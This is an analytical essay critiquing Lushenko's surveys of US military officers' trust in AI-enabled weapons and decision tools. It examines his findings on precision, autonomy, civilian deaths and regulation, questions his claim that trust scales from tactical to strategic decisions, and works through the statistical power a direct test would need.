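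The officers' ratings may not measure only trust. Trust matters when the outcome is uncertain, and these profiles told the officers the outcome. An officer who reads that a system has killed more than a thousand people may rate it badly because the result is appalling, even if the system performed as its designers expected. The officer who mentioned the "1k–2k" deaths wrote of distrusting "fielding" such a system, which is a judgement about adoption, or what the previous section called support. The fall of 0.31 probably combines distrust with disapproval, and a single rating can't separate them.

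Lushenko also uses the casualty results to argue against scholars such as Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that remote and autonomous weapons erode moral restraint. The ratings do show that these officers cared about civilian deaths when they saw the number in a survey. But a survey of this kind provides little evidence about how people behave after months of using such weapons, when the deaths are far away and perhaps uncounted.

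**Precision** mattered mostly at the top of the range. Going from moderate to substantial precision raised average trust by only 0.03, and the margins of error for the two averages overlap. Going from substantial to maximum raised it by another 0.08. If officers respond to real systems in the same way, a modest improvement in precision may add very little trust.

On **autonomy**, officers most trusted mixed-initiative systems, which do some of the work while a person keeps a say in it. As Lushenko expected, these averaged higher trust (0.68) than fully autonomous systems (0.59). Officers also trusted them more than manually operated systems, so trust did not simply rise with the amount of human control. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another wrote that they would never fully trust AI "no matter how good it is", but accepted that it is a big part of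 the future.

The officers seem to have cared more about autonomy than the American public did. In the public survey by Kreps and colleagues, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 points among the officers. The effects of accuracy were much closer, at 0.37 points for the public and 0.44 for the officers. The comparison is rough because the public survey also covered civilian uses and described the systems differently.

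Lushenko also tested whether the effect of autonomy depends on what the system is for, which is called an *interaction* between autonomy and purpose. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by 0.12 (p below 0.01). Since strikes and mixed-initiative control are both baselines, this probably means that autonomous strike systems scored 0.12 lower than strike systems under shared control. That is only slightly worse than the fall of 0.09 across all missions. The result is good evidence that officers dislike autonomous strike systems, but weaker evidence that they object to autonomy more in strikes than in other missions.

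Officers gave higher ratings to mixed-initiative systems with non-lethal jobs. Communications relay and protection each added 0.11 (p below 0.05), and intelligence collection added 0.10 (p below 0.10). One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which suggests why the features might work together. On that view, very high precision can partly replace human responsibility.

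**Regulation** raised trust, but the results don't support Lushenko's particular emphasis on *international* regulation. Trust averaged 0.67 for internationally regulated systems and 0.66 for systems under US regulation, a difference well within the margin of error. It averaged about 0.58 for unregulated systems. Officers evidently wanted the technology regulated, but on average it made almost no difference who regulated it, though a few did have a preference. One trusted American oversight but thought international oversight was important for ensuring compliance with international law rather than US domestic law.

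Lushenko had expected international rules to raise trust the most, partly because the armed forces train officers in the law of war and partly because broad oversight could spread the blame when something goes wrong. He notes that Kreps and colleagues found no effect of regulation on public support, so officers and civilians may differ on this. He advises leaders to explain how American policy on autonomous weapons fits with international law. Because the two averages are so close, clearly explaining the American rules alone might raise trust nearly as much.

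Autonomous weapons regulated by international rules are still largely hypothetical. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave an expert group two years to draft such rules and put off deciding whether the rules will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

**Platform and foreign users** made no clear difference. Average trust stayed around 0.65 whichever platform or country the profile named. Lushenko had predicted that officers would trust ground systems most, reasoning that leaders give extra weight to vivid information and that ground combat is especially vivid. He had also expected them to trust AI more when adversaries were using it, because they would not want to fall behind.

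I would not be right to read the second of these as proof that officers ignore what other countries do.

 

The survey included six countries, and each appeared in only about 140 ratings, so it could easily miss a small effect. Opposing reactions could also cancel out in the average. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident when an adversary had the technology, and one reasoned that China might already have developed ways to counter it. If others reacted as Lushenko predicted, the overall effect would be close to zero even though many officers cared whether an adversary had the technology.

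Nearly all of these averages are above the midpoint of 0.5, and among those Lushenko discusses, only the average for the deadliest systems is below it. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, and their written comments often are, but their ratings look more like moderate trust that bad features can reduce.

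### Which results are firm

The evidence is strongest for the effects of civilian deaths, precision and full autonomy, which have p-values below 0.001. The effect of international regulation is also well supported, and it grew slightly, to 0.10, when Lushenko added his controls. The effects of intelligence collection and a high contribution to the mission are smaller and less certain, but both persisted with the controls. Lushenko registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose hypotheses after seeing the data.

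The result for protection missions is weaker because it passes only the 0.10 significance threshold that Lushenko uses, not the 0.05 that many researchers require. The survey compared more than twenty versions of features with their baselines, so about two would have passed the looser threshold by chance even if none had mattered. Protection may well raise trust, since officers plausibly prefer it to strikes, but this experiment is not strong evidence that it does.

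The finding about Congress has the same statistical weakness, and its interpretation is a more serious problem. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI gave trust ratings 0.14 higher (p below 0.10), which looks larger than the effect of precision. But congressional approval was not one of the nine features that the computer assigned at random. Lushenko asked the officers for their opinions after they had rated the profiles. Officers with more faith in American institutions might both favour a role for Congress and trust the Army's technology. Lushenko writes that congressional authorisation "enhances" trust, but the data show only that the two opinions tend to go together. The comparison also rests on fewer than 100 people, because each officer has one opinion about Congress, however many profiles they rate.

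### What the sample and profiles allow

Lushenko surveyed officers he could reach, a convenience sample that he says does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. Random assignment still makes comparisons between features fair for the officers who took part, but the results can't show that sergeants, pilots or officers in another country would respond the same way. Lushenko ran a related survey of cadets the following month, which allows a comparison across ranks.

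Because the computer combined features freely, officers could see implausible profiles, such as a communications relay that killed hundreds of civilians. Lushenko accepts that such combinations may seem unrealistic, but argues that they reflect the uncertainty of military planning. This is only partly convincing, because a planner may not know how many people a strike will kill but would have good reason to think that a radio relay will kill nobody. The implausible profiles also affect the estimates, because an AMCE averages over every combination in the survey. In real wars, most civilian deaths from such systems would come from strikes, and officers might react differently to those deaths than to deaths caused by a relay.

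The officers seem to have taken the task seriously. Lushenko showed them the same profile before and after the main nine, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. His results also held when he accounted for an attention check and for response times, using limits of one and ten minutes. Careless answers would mostly pull the effects towards zero, so they are unlikely to explain the large ones. Still, consistency over a few minutes is a modest test, since some officers may have remembered their first answer. Even someone who took the full ten minutes had only about a minute for each profile.

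Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss or anxiety of real crisis decisions. The officers also had nothing at stake, and no commander or colleague was waiting for their answer. Under pressure, an officer might stop weighing nine features and consider only one or two, such as whether the system has been right so far that day.

The survey also measured opinions only once, more than two years before the war in Iran. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declined as they saw it make mistakes. Officers who have since used Maven, or have read about the school in Minab, may now weigh precision or human control differently.

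## The argument that the same factors apply at every level

The level of war was not one of the nine features that Lushenko varied. His data therefore can't show whether officers weigh precision or human control differently when a tool helps to end a war than when it helps to hit a missile launcher. For that step he relies on an argument, which Lushenko makes in two paragraphs of his introduction. It has three premises:

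1. Military personnel distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the war room. This suggests that they think about a technology's design and about the practical and moral effects of using it.
2. Senior officers have to fit tactical operations into campaign plans that serve strategic aims, so they may judge AI at all three levels by a common set of factors.
3. Senior British officers judge AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions by factors much like those in his survey.

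From these premises he concludes that attitudes of trust are "likely scalable". He cites the British study mainly to suggest that the pattern may hold in other countries. But if he describes the study correctly, it is also his only premise about what officers think of AI at each level.

### Telling the battlefield from the war room

Officers who treat two kinds of AI differently may still be judging both by the same standard. Suppose a colonel trusts a tool that finds vehicles in satellite images but distrusts one that drafts ultimatums, and explains that the first has passed years of tests and the second has passed none. The colonel has judged both tools by their test records. On this reading, officers who distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room are responding to features such as testing, which they can look for at any level.

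Lushenko's research method depends on a similar idea. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast from the Army War College, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed when people see military use of AI as legitimate. Lushenko said researchers testing this have to "get down to the attribute level of AI", because broad labels hide what people are reacting to.

But the colonel's reason might instead be that software should not draft ultimatums, however good its record. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, said something close to this in the podcast. He imagined commanders one day telling an AI to "Win this war", and thought this was "not the right level of decision making to hand over". Sparrow was talking about delegating decisions, so an officer could agree with him and still want AI advice on how to end a war. But for an officer who also objects to AI advice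 on strategy, higher precision would raise trust in a targeting tool and not in a strategic one, so the same factors would not apply at every level.

Officers who distinguish the battlefield from the war room could be doing either of these things, so we can't tell whether the premise supports the conclusion without knowing their reasons. Lushenko's sources for the premise don't show which they are doing. One is a survey of cadets that he conducted with Sparrow. He takes the terms "autonomy in motion" and "autonomy at rest" from *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), which reports a survey of the American public.

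Lushenko also believes that trust depends heavily on context. He says so in the article, and the abstract of his June 2026 seminar describes support for new battlefield technologies as "context dependent". The seminar was part of the Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*. In the podcast he described a survey of US Army chaplains about drone strikes. The chaplains' legal and moral judgements sometimes agreed and sometimes diverged widely, depending especially on whether the strikes were in a declared war zone.

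These views are consistent with the claim that the same factors apply at every level if context changes only how much officers trust a tool or how much each factor counts, but they are harder to reconcile with it if context can cancel a factor altogether. Lushenko's experiment provides slight evidence that context changes how much factors count, since officers gave extra trust to shared human and machine control when the mission was non-lethal. Moving to another level of war partly changes what the tool is for, so some factors would probably count more or less there.

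### Officers who work across the levels

The premise about senior officers' jobs is more persuasive. A colonel who plans a campaign has to ask whether the targets a tool finds are worth hitting, and whether hitting them will help to end the war. It would be strange for this colonel to care about accuracy and human control when reviewing the target list and forget about both when reviewing the campaign plan. Senior officers have also shared decades of training. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between the ranks in his sample, which he attributes to a strong professional culture. (With about 100 officers, he could easily have missed moderate differences.)

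Still, people whose job is to connect two activities often have the best reasons to judge them differently. A hospital director is responsible for both the operating theatre and the pharmacy, which depend on each other, but will probably judge a surgical robot by its patients' complications and stock-control software by how often drugs run out. Combining these into a single factor, "whether it works", would be little help to anyone designing either product.

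Officers who share a culture can also give the same answers for different reasons. Lushenko said in the podcast that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their leaders describe AI as essential to keeping an advantage over enemies. He was talking about support, whereas his survey measured trust, but if official enthusiasm can shape what officers say about adopting AI, it might also lead them to give similar answers about its use at different levels.

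Even if the premise is true, it covers only senior officers. Captains and sergeants work most closely with tactical tools, but their job isn't to connect battles to war aims. Lushenko's follow-up survey suggests that junior people may use different standards, since cadets were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems. The premise suggests only that a general might judge tools used by captains and by cabinets on the same factors, but an army that wants to apply lessons from its captains to its generals needs both groups to share those factors.

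### The British study

Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues found that senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College draw on "a defined set of factors" when they judge AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. If this is right, it is valuable evidence because the officers considered each level.

But *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) is about human augmentation, which means using science or technology to take a person's body or mind beyond its normal limits. One example would be a drug that keeps a healthy pilot alert for two days. Neither AI nor the levels of war appears in the paper's abstract or keywords. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online, asking how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were for developing and adopting augmentation.

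The principles covered informed consent, privacy, dignity, equity, necessity, transparency, accountability, ongoing review, international law and the wider effects on society. International law closely matches one of Lushenko's features, international regulation. Accountability and ongoing review are somewhat related to oversight, and necessity might loosely correspond to a contribution to the mission. But the two lists do not seem "largely consistent", because none of the principles corresponds to precision, autonomy or the number of soldiers saved, and Lushenko's survey did not cover consent, dignity, equity or privacy.

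The participants also rated principles for augmentation, not their trust in a technology. A soldier can think informed consent is essential before the army gives anyone a drug, whether or not the soldier trusts the drug to work. Even if AI came up in the focus groups, the ratings would still be about principles.

The small sample is a less serious problem. With 43 respondents, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and dividing the respondents among three levels would leave about 14 at each.

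Lushenko may have had other research by the same team in mind, but this study is the only work by Miron in his references, and it gives his claim almost no support.

Another problem with inferring a common set of factors from studies like these is that participants mostly reacted to a list the researchers gave them. Miron's team wrote the nine principles, and Lushenko chose the nine features. If researchers used one list at every level, officers would seem to draw on the same factors partly because they couldn't rate any others. Open questions reduce this problem, and Lushenko did ask his officers to explain their answers in their own words, but he didn't ask them to do so for each level.

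### One experiment, two descriptions

Lushenko describes his survey as evidence about AI in "strategic-level deliberations" and argues that the results probably apply to the lower levels too. He assumes that the survey was in fact about the strategic level.

In the scenario, the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko calls this strategic, arguing that ground forces decide the outcome of large wars, especially because they have to occupy territory. That fairly describes the setting, but the technology carries out strikes, collects intelligence, relays communications or protects troops. Nobody consults it about whether to start, widen or end the war. By NATO's test, which depends mainly on the kind of decision, most of these jobs are tactical or operational, though the war itself is strategically important.

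Lushenko himself first presented what appears to be the same experiment as research about the battlefield. A month after the survey, he introduced the subject with fully autonomous weapons, such as the Air Force's "Loyal Wingman" drone, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). His Modern War Institute article of January 2024, which the Brookings Institution reprinted as *Trust but verify* (2024), was about trust in partnering with AI "on the battlefield". That May, ANU's seminar flyer, *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (2024), used the same description. By June 2025, when he spoke at the British International Studies Association's conference, the title had become "AI, Trust, and the War-Room".

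The 2024 and 2026 articles match closely. They give the same month, war colleges, number of features and rating scale, and they quote the same officers, including the one who wanted precision above 95 per cent. Both also report the main finding in nearly the same words, that trust depends on a "tightly calibrated set" of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

The officers' answers to Lushenko's survey are not evidence about strategic advice, even under the 2026 article's new title. The article appeared in a special issue called *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, and it was reasonable for Lushenko to reuse his data to ask what the survey could contribute to that subject.

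Lushenko writes as if he had measured trust at the strategic level and wanted to extend the result down to campaigns and battles. But if the officers were mostly thinking about a battlefield technology, he has to extend the result up to the strategic level. The article's main claim, that it explains trust in AI for strategic decisions, then depends on "likely scalable", which would otherwise be a side remark about wider relevance.

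Wood and colleagues have already accepted the strategic description, recommending Lushenko's article in a footnote as an "empirical analysis of the impact of AI on strategic-level decision-making". Lushenko did not measure AI's impact on decisions at any level, but a reader who knows the article only from this footnote could easily think he did.

The date of the survey makes the battlefield reading more likely. In October 2023 ChatGPT was less than a year old, and an officer who read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" with an aerial, ground or space platform would probably have pictured a drone or another machine. General-purpose language models have become far more capable since then, and one model can now summarise a patrol report and assess an enemy government's options. Officers who use such a model every day might start to judge it by one standard for every task. Or they might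 notice that it does some tasks much better than others and become more careful to distinguish between them. The 2023 answers can't show which has happened.

### What the nine features would mean at each level

If someone repeated the survey with clearly tactical, operational and strategic scenarios, though, each feature would need a meaning at every level. The table gives the most natural meanings.

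| Feature | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The aircraft, vehicle or satellite that carries the system | The mix of sensors and vehicles that a campaign relies on | Almost irrelevant, since the adviser is software on a server |
| Purpose | To strike, scout, relay messages or protect a unit | To order operations and share out fuel, aircraft and troops | To advise on deterring, starting, widening or ending a war |
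| Precision | The share of marked targets that are real | The share of forecasts, such as fuel needs or enemy movements, that come close enough | Unclear: perhaps the share of predictions about governments that come true |
| Autonomy | Whether a person approves each shot | Whether the staff can change a plan before it becomes orders | Whether leaders have other advice and time to consider it |
| Civilian deaths | Deaths from one strike | Deaths over a whole campaign | Deaths in a war that the advice helped to start, prolong or end |
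| Soldiers saved | Members of a unit who would otherwise have died | Lower losses than under another plan | Lives saved by a war that stayed small or never began |
| Contribution to the mission | The target is destroyed or the unit gets home | The campaign reaches its objective | The war achieves its aims, which leaders may have changed on the way |
| Regulation | Rules on weapons and targets | Rules of engagement, including those of allies | Law on going to war, and any rules on AI advice to leaders |
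| Other countries' use | The enemy may know how to jam or fool the system | The enemy may predict the plan | Each side's software may react to the other's during a crisis |

Several of these features keep a recognisable meaning at every level, since any officer can ask whether a person is in control and which rules apply. But *platform* barely applies at the strategic level, and the meaning of *precision* changes so much that it may no longer be the same factor.

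In Lushenko's account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, high precision implies few false positives, meaning cases in which the system reports a target that isn't there. The usual formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}$$

If a tool marks 100 objects as launchers and 95 of them are launchers, its precision is 0.95.

A false positive is hard to define in advice on ending a war. Suppose a tool reports that the enemy will accept a ceasefire along the current front line. If the government makes the offer and the enemy refuses, the report was a false positive. If the enemy accepts, spends six months rearming and attacks again, the report was correct as a prediction that the enemy would sign, but badly wrong if the government took it to mean peace. If the government never makes the offer, nobody learns whether the report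 was true.

Precision also doesn't measure the opportunities a tool misses. A tool that almost never identifies a chance for peace could have perfect precision while a war continues for years longer than necessary. Missed targets matter on the battlefield too, but another sensor may find a missed launcher an hour later, while a government may never find out that its enemy was ready to talk.

Even with an agreed definition, officers could rarely check a strategic tool's precision. The officer who wanted precision above 95 per cent would need at least 59 reports, all of them correct, to be 95 per cent confident that the tool met that standard, because a tool with a precision of exactly 0.95 would manage that run less than 5 per cent of the time ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). A busy targeting cell might check 59 reports in a few days, but no government ends enough wars to test a strategic tool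 this way. Analysts could test the tool on past wars instead, but a language model may have learned from its training data how those wars ended.

A survey could miss this problem. Officers at every level would probably put more trust in a system described as having "maximum precision", because nobody prefers an inaccurate one. Researchers would then report that precision is a common factor, even though one officer was thinking of launchers and another of foreign governments, and nobody could give the second officer a precision figure.

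Casualties raise a similar difficulty. A strike's death toll is hard to establish, but investigators can visit the site. Working out how many soldiers an AI adviser saved by recommending restraint means estimating the losses in a war that didn't happen. Officers might also react much less strongly to the same figure in a strategic scenario, because two hundred civilian deaths is a terrible result for one strike but a small toll for a war between major powers.

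Lushenko could reply that these are differences of detail, and that the broad considerations, which he summarizes as how AI is used, for what outcomes and with what oversight, stay the same. Officers at every level surely care about all three, but so do people making many decisions outside the military. Defining the factors this broadly makes the claim more likely to be true but less useful to an army. Knowing that strategic advisers care about "outcomes" doesn't help a developer design a tool for them, but a developer who learns that they want to see a tool's past forecasts can add a page that displays them.

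Human control may be the factor that best balances breadth and usefulness. "A person makes the final decision" means much the same for a missile strike as for a ceasefire offer, and it is specific enough to guide a developer. But human control may vary less at the strategic level. Few governments would let software decide to go to war, so the practical question there is usually how much the software influences people who could, in principle, ignore it.

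There may also be factors that matter at one level and do not appear among the nine. Lushenko himself names crisis escalation as a special danger of military AI, but no profile in his survey mentioned it. If a strategic adviser trusts a tool less because it tends to recommend escalation, and a captain using a targeting tool never thinks about that, "same factors" is false even if all nine features matter everywhere. (One could call escalation another "outcome", at the price of making that category broader still.)

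Public reaction may be another such factor. Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, argued in the podcast that civilians would deeply distrust an invading force if they learned that AI was making its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed all the laws of war. Someone advising a cabinet might well consider this when deciding whether to rely on AI. Lushenko deliberately defines trust by expected performance and excludes legitimacy, so his framework has no obvious place for this concern.

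The institution around the tool could matter as well. In their RUSI paper on military command, Balis and O'Neill call trust in the wider organisation the most difficult dimension of trust in AI, and arguably the most critical. Lushenko varied who regulated the technology, but not who built it, who tested it or whether the staff using it habitually questioned its output. An officer in a small targeting cell may know these things personally, but one who receives a strategic assessment after it has passed through four offices has to trust all four.

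### Lushenko's reply

Lushenko says only that scalability is "likely" and that senior officers "may" use common factors. He suggests that researchers who doubt the claim can test it by adding scenarios to his survey that are explicitly about strategic deliberations, such as decisions on deterrence or on ending a war. In his 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, he had already listed the "echelon of use", roughly the size of the headquarters that uses the system, as a possible influence on trust that needed more study.

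This is a reasonable position for an early study of a group that researchers rarely reach. But it is a significant concession, because the need to add explicitly strategic scenarios implies that the original one was not explicitly strategic.

"Likely" is still too strong for the evidence he gives. The officers would have given the same ratings whether or not they apply the same factors at other levels, so the survey can't make the claim more probable. Without the British study, the case rests on what we would expect of senior officers anyway. They plausibly care about accuracy, human control and civilian deaths at every level. We have much less reason to expect that the factors would match in detail, or that strategic advisers would have no important concerns of their own.

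### What a direct test would need

Lushenko's suggested additions would provide strategic ratings. To compare levels, researchers would also need to include tactical and operational scenarios in the same survey and describe the tool the same way in each. Otherwise, differences between the old and new results could come from the survey's wording, the year it was conducted or the officers who took it.

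The simplest design would make the level of war a tenth feature. A computer would randomly assign each profile to a tactical, operational or strategic decision. The tool should be decision support at all three levels, so that officers don't compare an armed drone with a strategic adviser. Precision would need a neutral description, such as "right in 95 of 100 earlier cases". The profiles should also give expected deaths instead of known ones, since officers must decide whether to trust advice before they see the result.

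This design could test "same amount" quite cheaply. The confidence intervals that Lushenko reports imply that his estimated effects have standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. With the larger figure, a survey of about 100 officers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.08 in average trust between two levels. (The usual rule is to multiply the standard error by 2.8.)

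Testing whether a feature has the same *effect* at each level is much harder. Only a third of the ratings would come from each level, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{3}$. Subtracting one level's effect from another's multiplies it by a further $\sqrt{2}$:

$$0.03 \times \sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.073$$

Multiplying by 2.8 again gives about 0.2, so a survey of the original size would reliably detect only differences between levels of about 0.2 or more. In the 2023 survey, maximum precision raised trust by 0.11. If its true effect were 0.11 for tactical decisions and zero for strategic ones, the claim that the same factors apply at every level would be false, but a new survey of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Of the main effects in the original results, only that of civilian deaths, at 0.31, is large enough that the new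 survey would very likely detect its absence at one level.

Finding no significant difference would not show that Lushenko is right either. The margin of error would be about 0.14 in each direction, so even if the estimated difference were exactly zero, the real difference could be larger than the effect of precision.

The next table shows roughly how many officers a survey would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting differences of various sizes, if each officer rated nine profiles spread evenly across the levels. The two right-hand columns use the largest and smallest standard errors in Lushenko's survey.

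| Difference in a feature's effect between two levels | Officers needed if the original standard error is 0.03 | Officers needed if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 110 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 420 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 1,700 | 750 |

A test would therefore need a few hundred officers to detect differences of 0.10. Military samples of this size are possible. Nearly 500 cadets answered Lushenko's follow-up survey, and *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting tool.

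Senior officers are scarcer than cadets or ordinary soldiers, so researchers would probably have to survey several years' classes or involve the staff colleges of allied countries. As long as every officer rated tools at all three levels, differences between years or countries would not distort the comparison between levels. Officers might notice that the level kept changing and try to look consistent or show that they understood the difference. Researchers could check for this by comparing only the first profile each officer rated, but that would use just one of each officer's nine ratings and need a much larger sample.

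## Experiments that vary the level of decision or the rank of the respondent

Lushenko also ran an experiment that varied the level of decision, at the same two war colleges and in the same month as the nine-feature survey. He described it that November in *AI and the future of warfare*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Lushenko, 2023). There he refers to the nine-feature survey as "another ongoing study", so the two experiments are separate, although some officers may have taken part in both. His 2026 article does not cite this experiment, even though the experiment bears more directly on whether trust is scalable than anything he does cite.

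### Two levels and two kinds of oversight

Lushenko randomly assigned the officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI-enhanced military technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions and overseen by either a human or a machine. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that left out both details. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

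The four combinations have nicknames, two of them from Greek myth. A centaur is human above the waist and horse below, and a minotaur is a man with a bull's head and tail.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | "Centaur": people control machines in battle, for example to destroy an enemy arms cache | "Minotaur": a machine controls people in battle, from foot patrols to groups of warships |
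| Strategic decisions | "Mosaic": algorithms forecast enemy moves and compare strategies while people supervise | "Singleton": a machine shapes the course of the war with little or no human supervision |

Officers had the least trust in strategic AI under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 per cent below the baseline group's, compared with 10.5 per cent below for strategic AI under human oversight. Support for strategic AI under machine oversight also fell, by 18.3 per cent. But support for tactical AI under machine oversight rose by about 6.5 per cent, making it the most supported of the four types.

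If the baseline group's average were 3 out of 5 and these percentages were relative to that average, a fall of 18.8 per cent would be a little over half a point, and a fall of 10.5 per cent would be about a third of a point.

Lushenko concludes that officers' trust in AI depends on the level of decision and the type of oversight. He compares their attitudes to a remark by Kenneth Payne of King's College London that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists".

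### Comparing like with like

Differences from the baseline group are hard to interpret because nobody knows what those officers pictured. In October 2023, many of them may have imagined a drone with a human operator. Comparing two of the four main groups that differ only in level, or only in oversight, is more informative because it shows whether that one factor matters.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
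|---|---|---|
| Tactical and strategic AI, both under machine oversight | Level | Support is about 25 points lower for strategic AI, and trust is lower too |
| Tactical and strategic AI, both under human oversight | Level | Lushenko charts this but does not discuss it |
| Human and machine oversight of strategic AI | Oversight | Trust is about 8 points lower under machine oversight |
| Human and machine oversight of tactical AI | Oversight | Support is higher under machine oversight |

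(The points are percentages of the baseline group's average.)

The first comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the level matters. Lushenko doesn't report a direct test of the 25-point gap in support, but the fall of 18.3 per cent was statistically significant, so a larger gap between groups of similar size very probably is too. Officers also trusted strategic AI under machine oversight least of all, though his text doesn't give the size of the gap in trust.

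This counts against the "same amount" version of scalable trust, at least for AI under machine oversight. It is consistent with the "same factors" version, because officers could trust strategic AI less overall and still want precision and human oversight at both levels.

The experiment can test the "same factors" claim for one factor, human oversight. At the strategic level, human oversight raised trust by about 8 points (18.8 minus 10.5). If oversight has the same weight at both levels, it should also raise trust by about 8 points at the tactical level. If it matters at both levels but not necessarily equally, it should still raise tactical trust by some amount.

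The results for support are a reason not to assume that human oversight is a common factor in trust across levels. Officers supported tactical AI more under machine oversight than under human oversight. Lushenko writes that support at the strategic level "largely mirrored" trust, which implies that officers preferred human oversight there. If both differences are real, human oversight raised support at the strategic level and lowered it at the tactical level, so it isn't a common factor for support. Trust may follow a different pattern. Still, Lushenko's statement that officers "consistently prefer human control" describes his strategic results much better than his tactical ones.

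The comparison between levels is also flawed because the two kinds of AI under machine oversight differ in how much authority they have. The tactical one directs patrols and ships in battle, presumably to carry out a plan that people have chosen. The strategic one has what Lushenko calls "extraordinary latitude" to shape the war. An officer might object to the strategic AI because of its level or because of its greater authority, and would give the same low rating in either case. A fairer test would give both machines similar authority, for example by letting each recommend one option that takes effect unless a person objects within an hour.

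### Significant and non-significant effects

Lushenko found that average trust was significantly lower for strategic AI than for the baseline under both kinds of oversight. When he instead estimated the change in the probability of trust, only the effect for machine oversight was significant.

A significant effect and a non-significant effect may not differ significantly from each other, so the second result doesn't establish that officers object to machine oversight of strategic AI but not to human oversight of it. If each group's gap from the baseline had a standard error of 8 points, the fall of 18.8 would be significant (p ≈ 0.02) and the fall of 10.5 would not (p ≈ 0.19). The two groups differ by only 8.3 points, and if all the groups are equally large and equally varied, that difference would also have a standard error of 8. Its p-value would be about 0.30, so chance could easily explain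 it.

The same problem can arise when both effects are significant. With a standard error of 5 points, both falls would be significant at the 0.05 level, but the difference between them would not be (p ≈ 0.10).

Lushenko doesn't say in the article how many officers took part, but we can estimate how many he needed. If the baseline average was 3, the 8.3 per cent gap is a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of one step, which is plausible for such a scale, he needed about 250 officers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. The nine-feature survey got nearly 100 good responses in total. Unless this experiment was far larger, it could not reliably show whether human oversight makes officers trust strategic AI more.

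The nine-feature survey is better evidence on that factor because each officer rated nine profiles instead of one scenario. Full autonomy clearly lowered trust in that survey, though mostly for what looks like battlefield technology.

The average ratings from the two experiments aren't comparable. In the nine-feature survey, a rating of 1 meant "strong distrust", but here it meant low trust. An officer with no opinion about a new system might choose 3 on the first scale and 1 or 2 on the second. This may partly explain why Lushenko calls the officers "generally distrusting" in the *Bulletin*, although most averages in the nine-feature survey were above the midpoint.

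### The missing operational level

None of the groups read about operational decisions, so the experiment can't test a claim about all three levels. Trust at the operational level also might not fall between trust at the other two. Officers might trust campaign software more than tactical or strategic AI, because they can check a forecast of fuel use within days and a wrong forecast rarely kills anyone directly.

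The strategic groups may have included some operational work. Lushenko describes strategic AI under human oversight as choosing a strategy, but also as predicting enemy courses of action and adjusting logistics for long supply lines in the Indo-Pacific. By NATO's definitions, a campaign staff does much of that at the operational level. The article describes the four types of warfare but does not reproduce the scenarios, so it is unclear whether officers in the strategic groups were thinking about war aims or logistics.

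Because officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight, Lushenko asks whether they might also support handing nuclear command and control to AI at the tactical level. This stretches the tactical results a long way. He admits the idea "may seem outlandish" and wants far more testing.

The experiment gives very little reason to expect this. His description of the four groups doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and officers probably liked tactical AI partly because the damage from a tactical mistake is usually limited. A nuclear strike on one tank column would have a tactical target but could start a nuclear war. "Level" can mean the size of the headquarters or the reach of the effects, and the two meanings conflict here. An officer who cares about the effects would treat the decision as strategic.

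### Supporting AI without trusting it

Lushenko found that officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. This gap appeared mostly in that one group. Kreps and colleagues had also found more support than trust among the American public.

Lushenko's explanation is that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which senior leaders consider the key to beating a strong enemy. Army and Navy plans for future war already assume this kind of fighting. Officers may therefore "feel obliged to embrace" it against their own preferences.

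Officers who support a system they don't trust may be setting aside their own preferences to defer to their leaders. Or they may expect the next version to be better, like the major who distrusted a target list but wanted the army to buy more copies of the tool. Either explanation would produce high support and low trust, so the ratings alone can't distinguish them. Researchers could test for deference by telling a random half of officers that the chiefs of staff have endorsed the system. If support rises in that half but trust doesn't, deference probably explains some of the support.

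Fear of falling behind is another possible explanation for the gap between officers' support for AI and their trust in it. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to adopt it too tended to trust AI more. If rivalry raises both trust and support, it won't necessarily create a gap between them. However, this is only a correlation, and in the nine-feature survey it made no clear difference whether a profile listed China, Russia or an ally as another user. Officers who believe in an arms race may simply be more enthusiastic about military technology.

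Because of this gap, support is a poor substitute for trust in comparisons across levels. An army that asked its officers only whether they approve of AI would find the most support for machines that direct soldiers in battle, but those same officers might keep overriding the machines.

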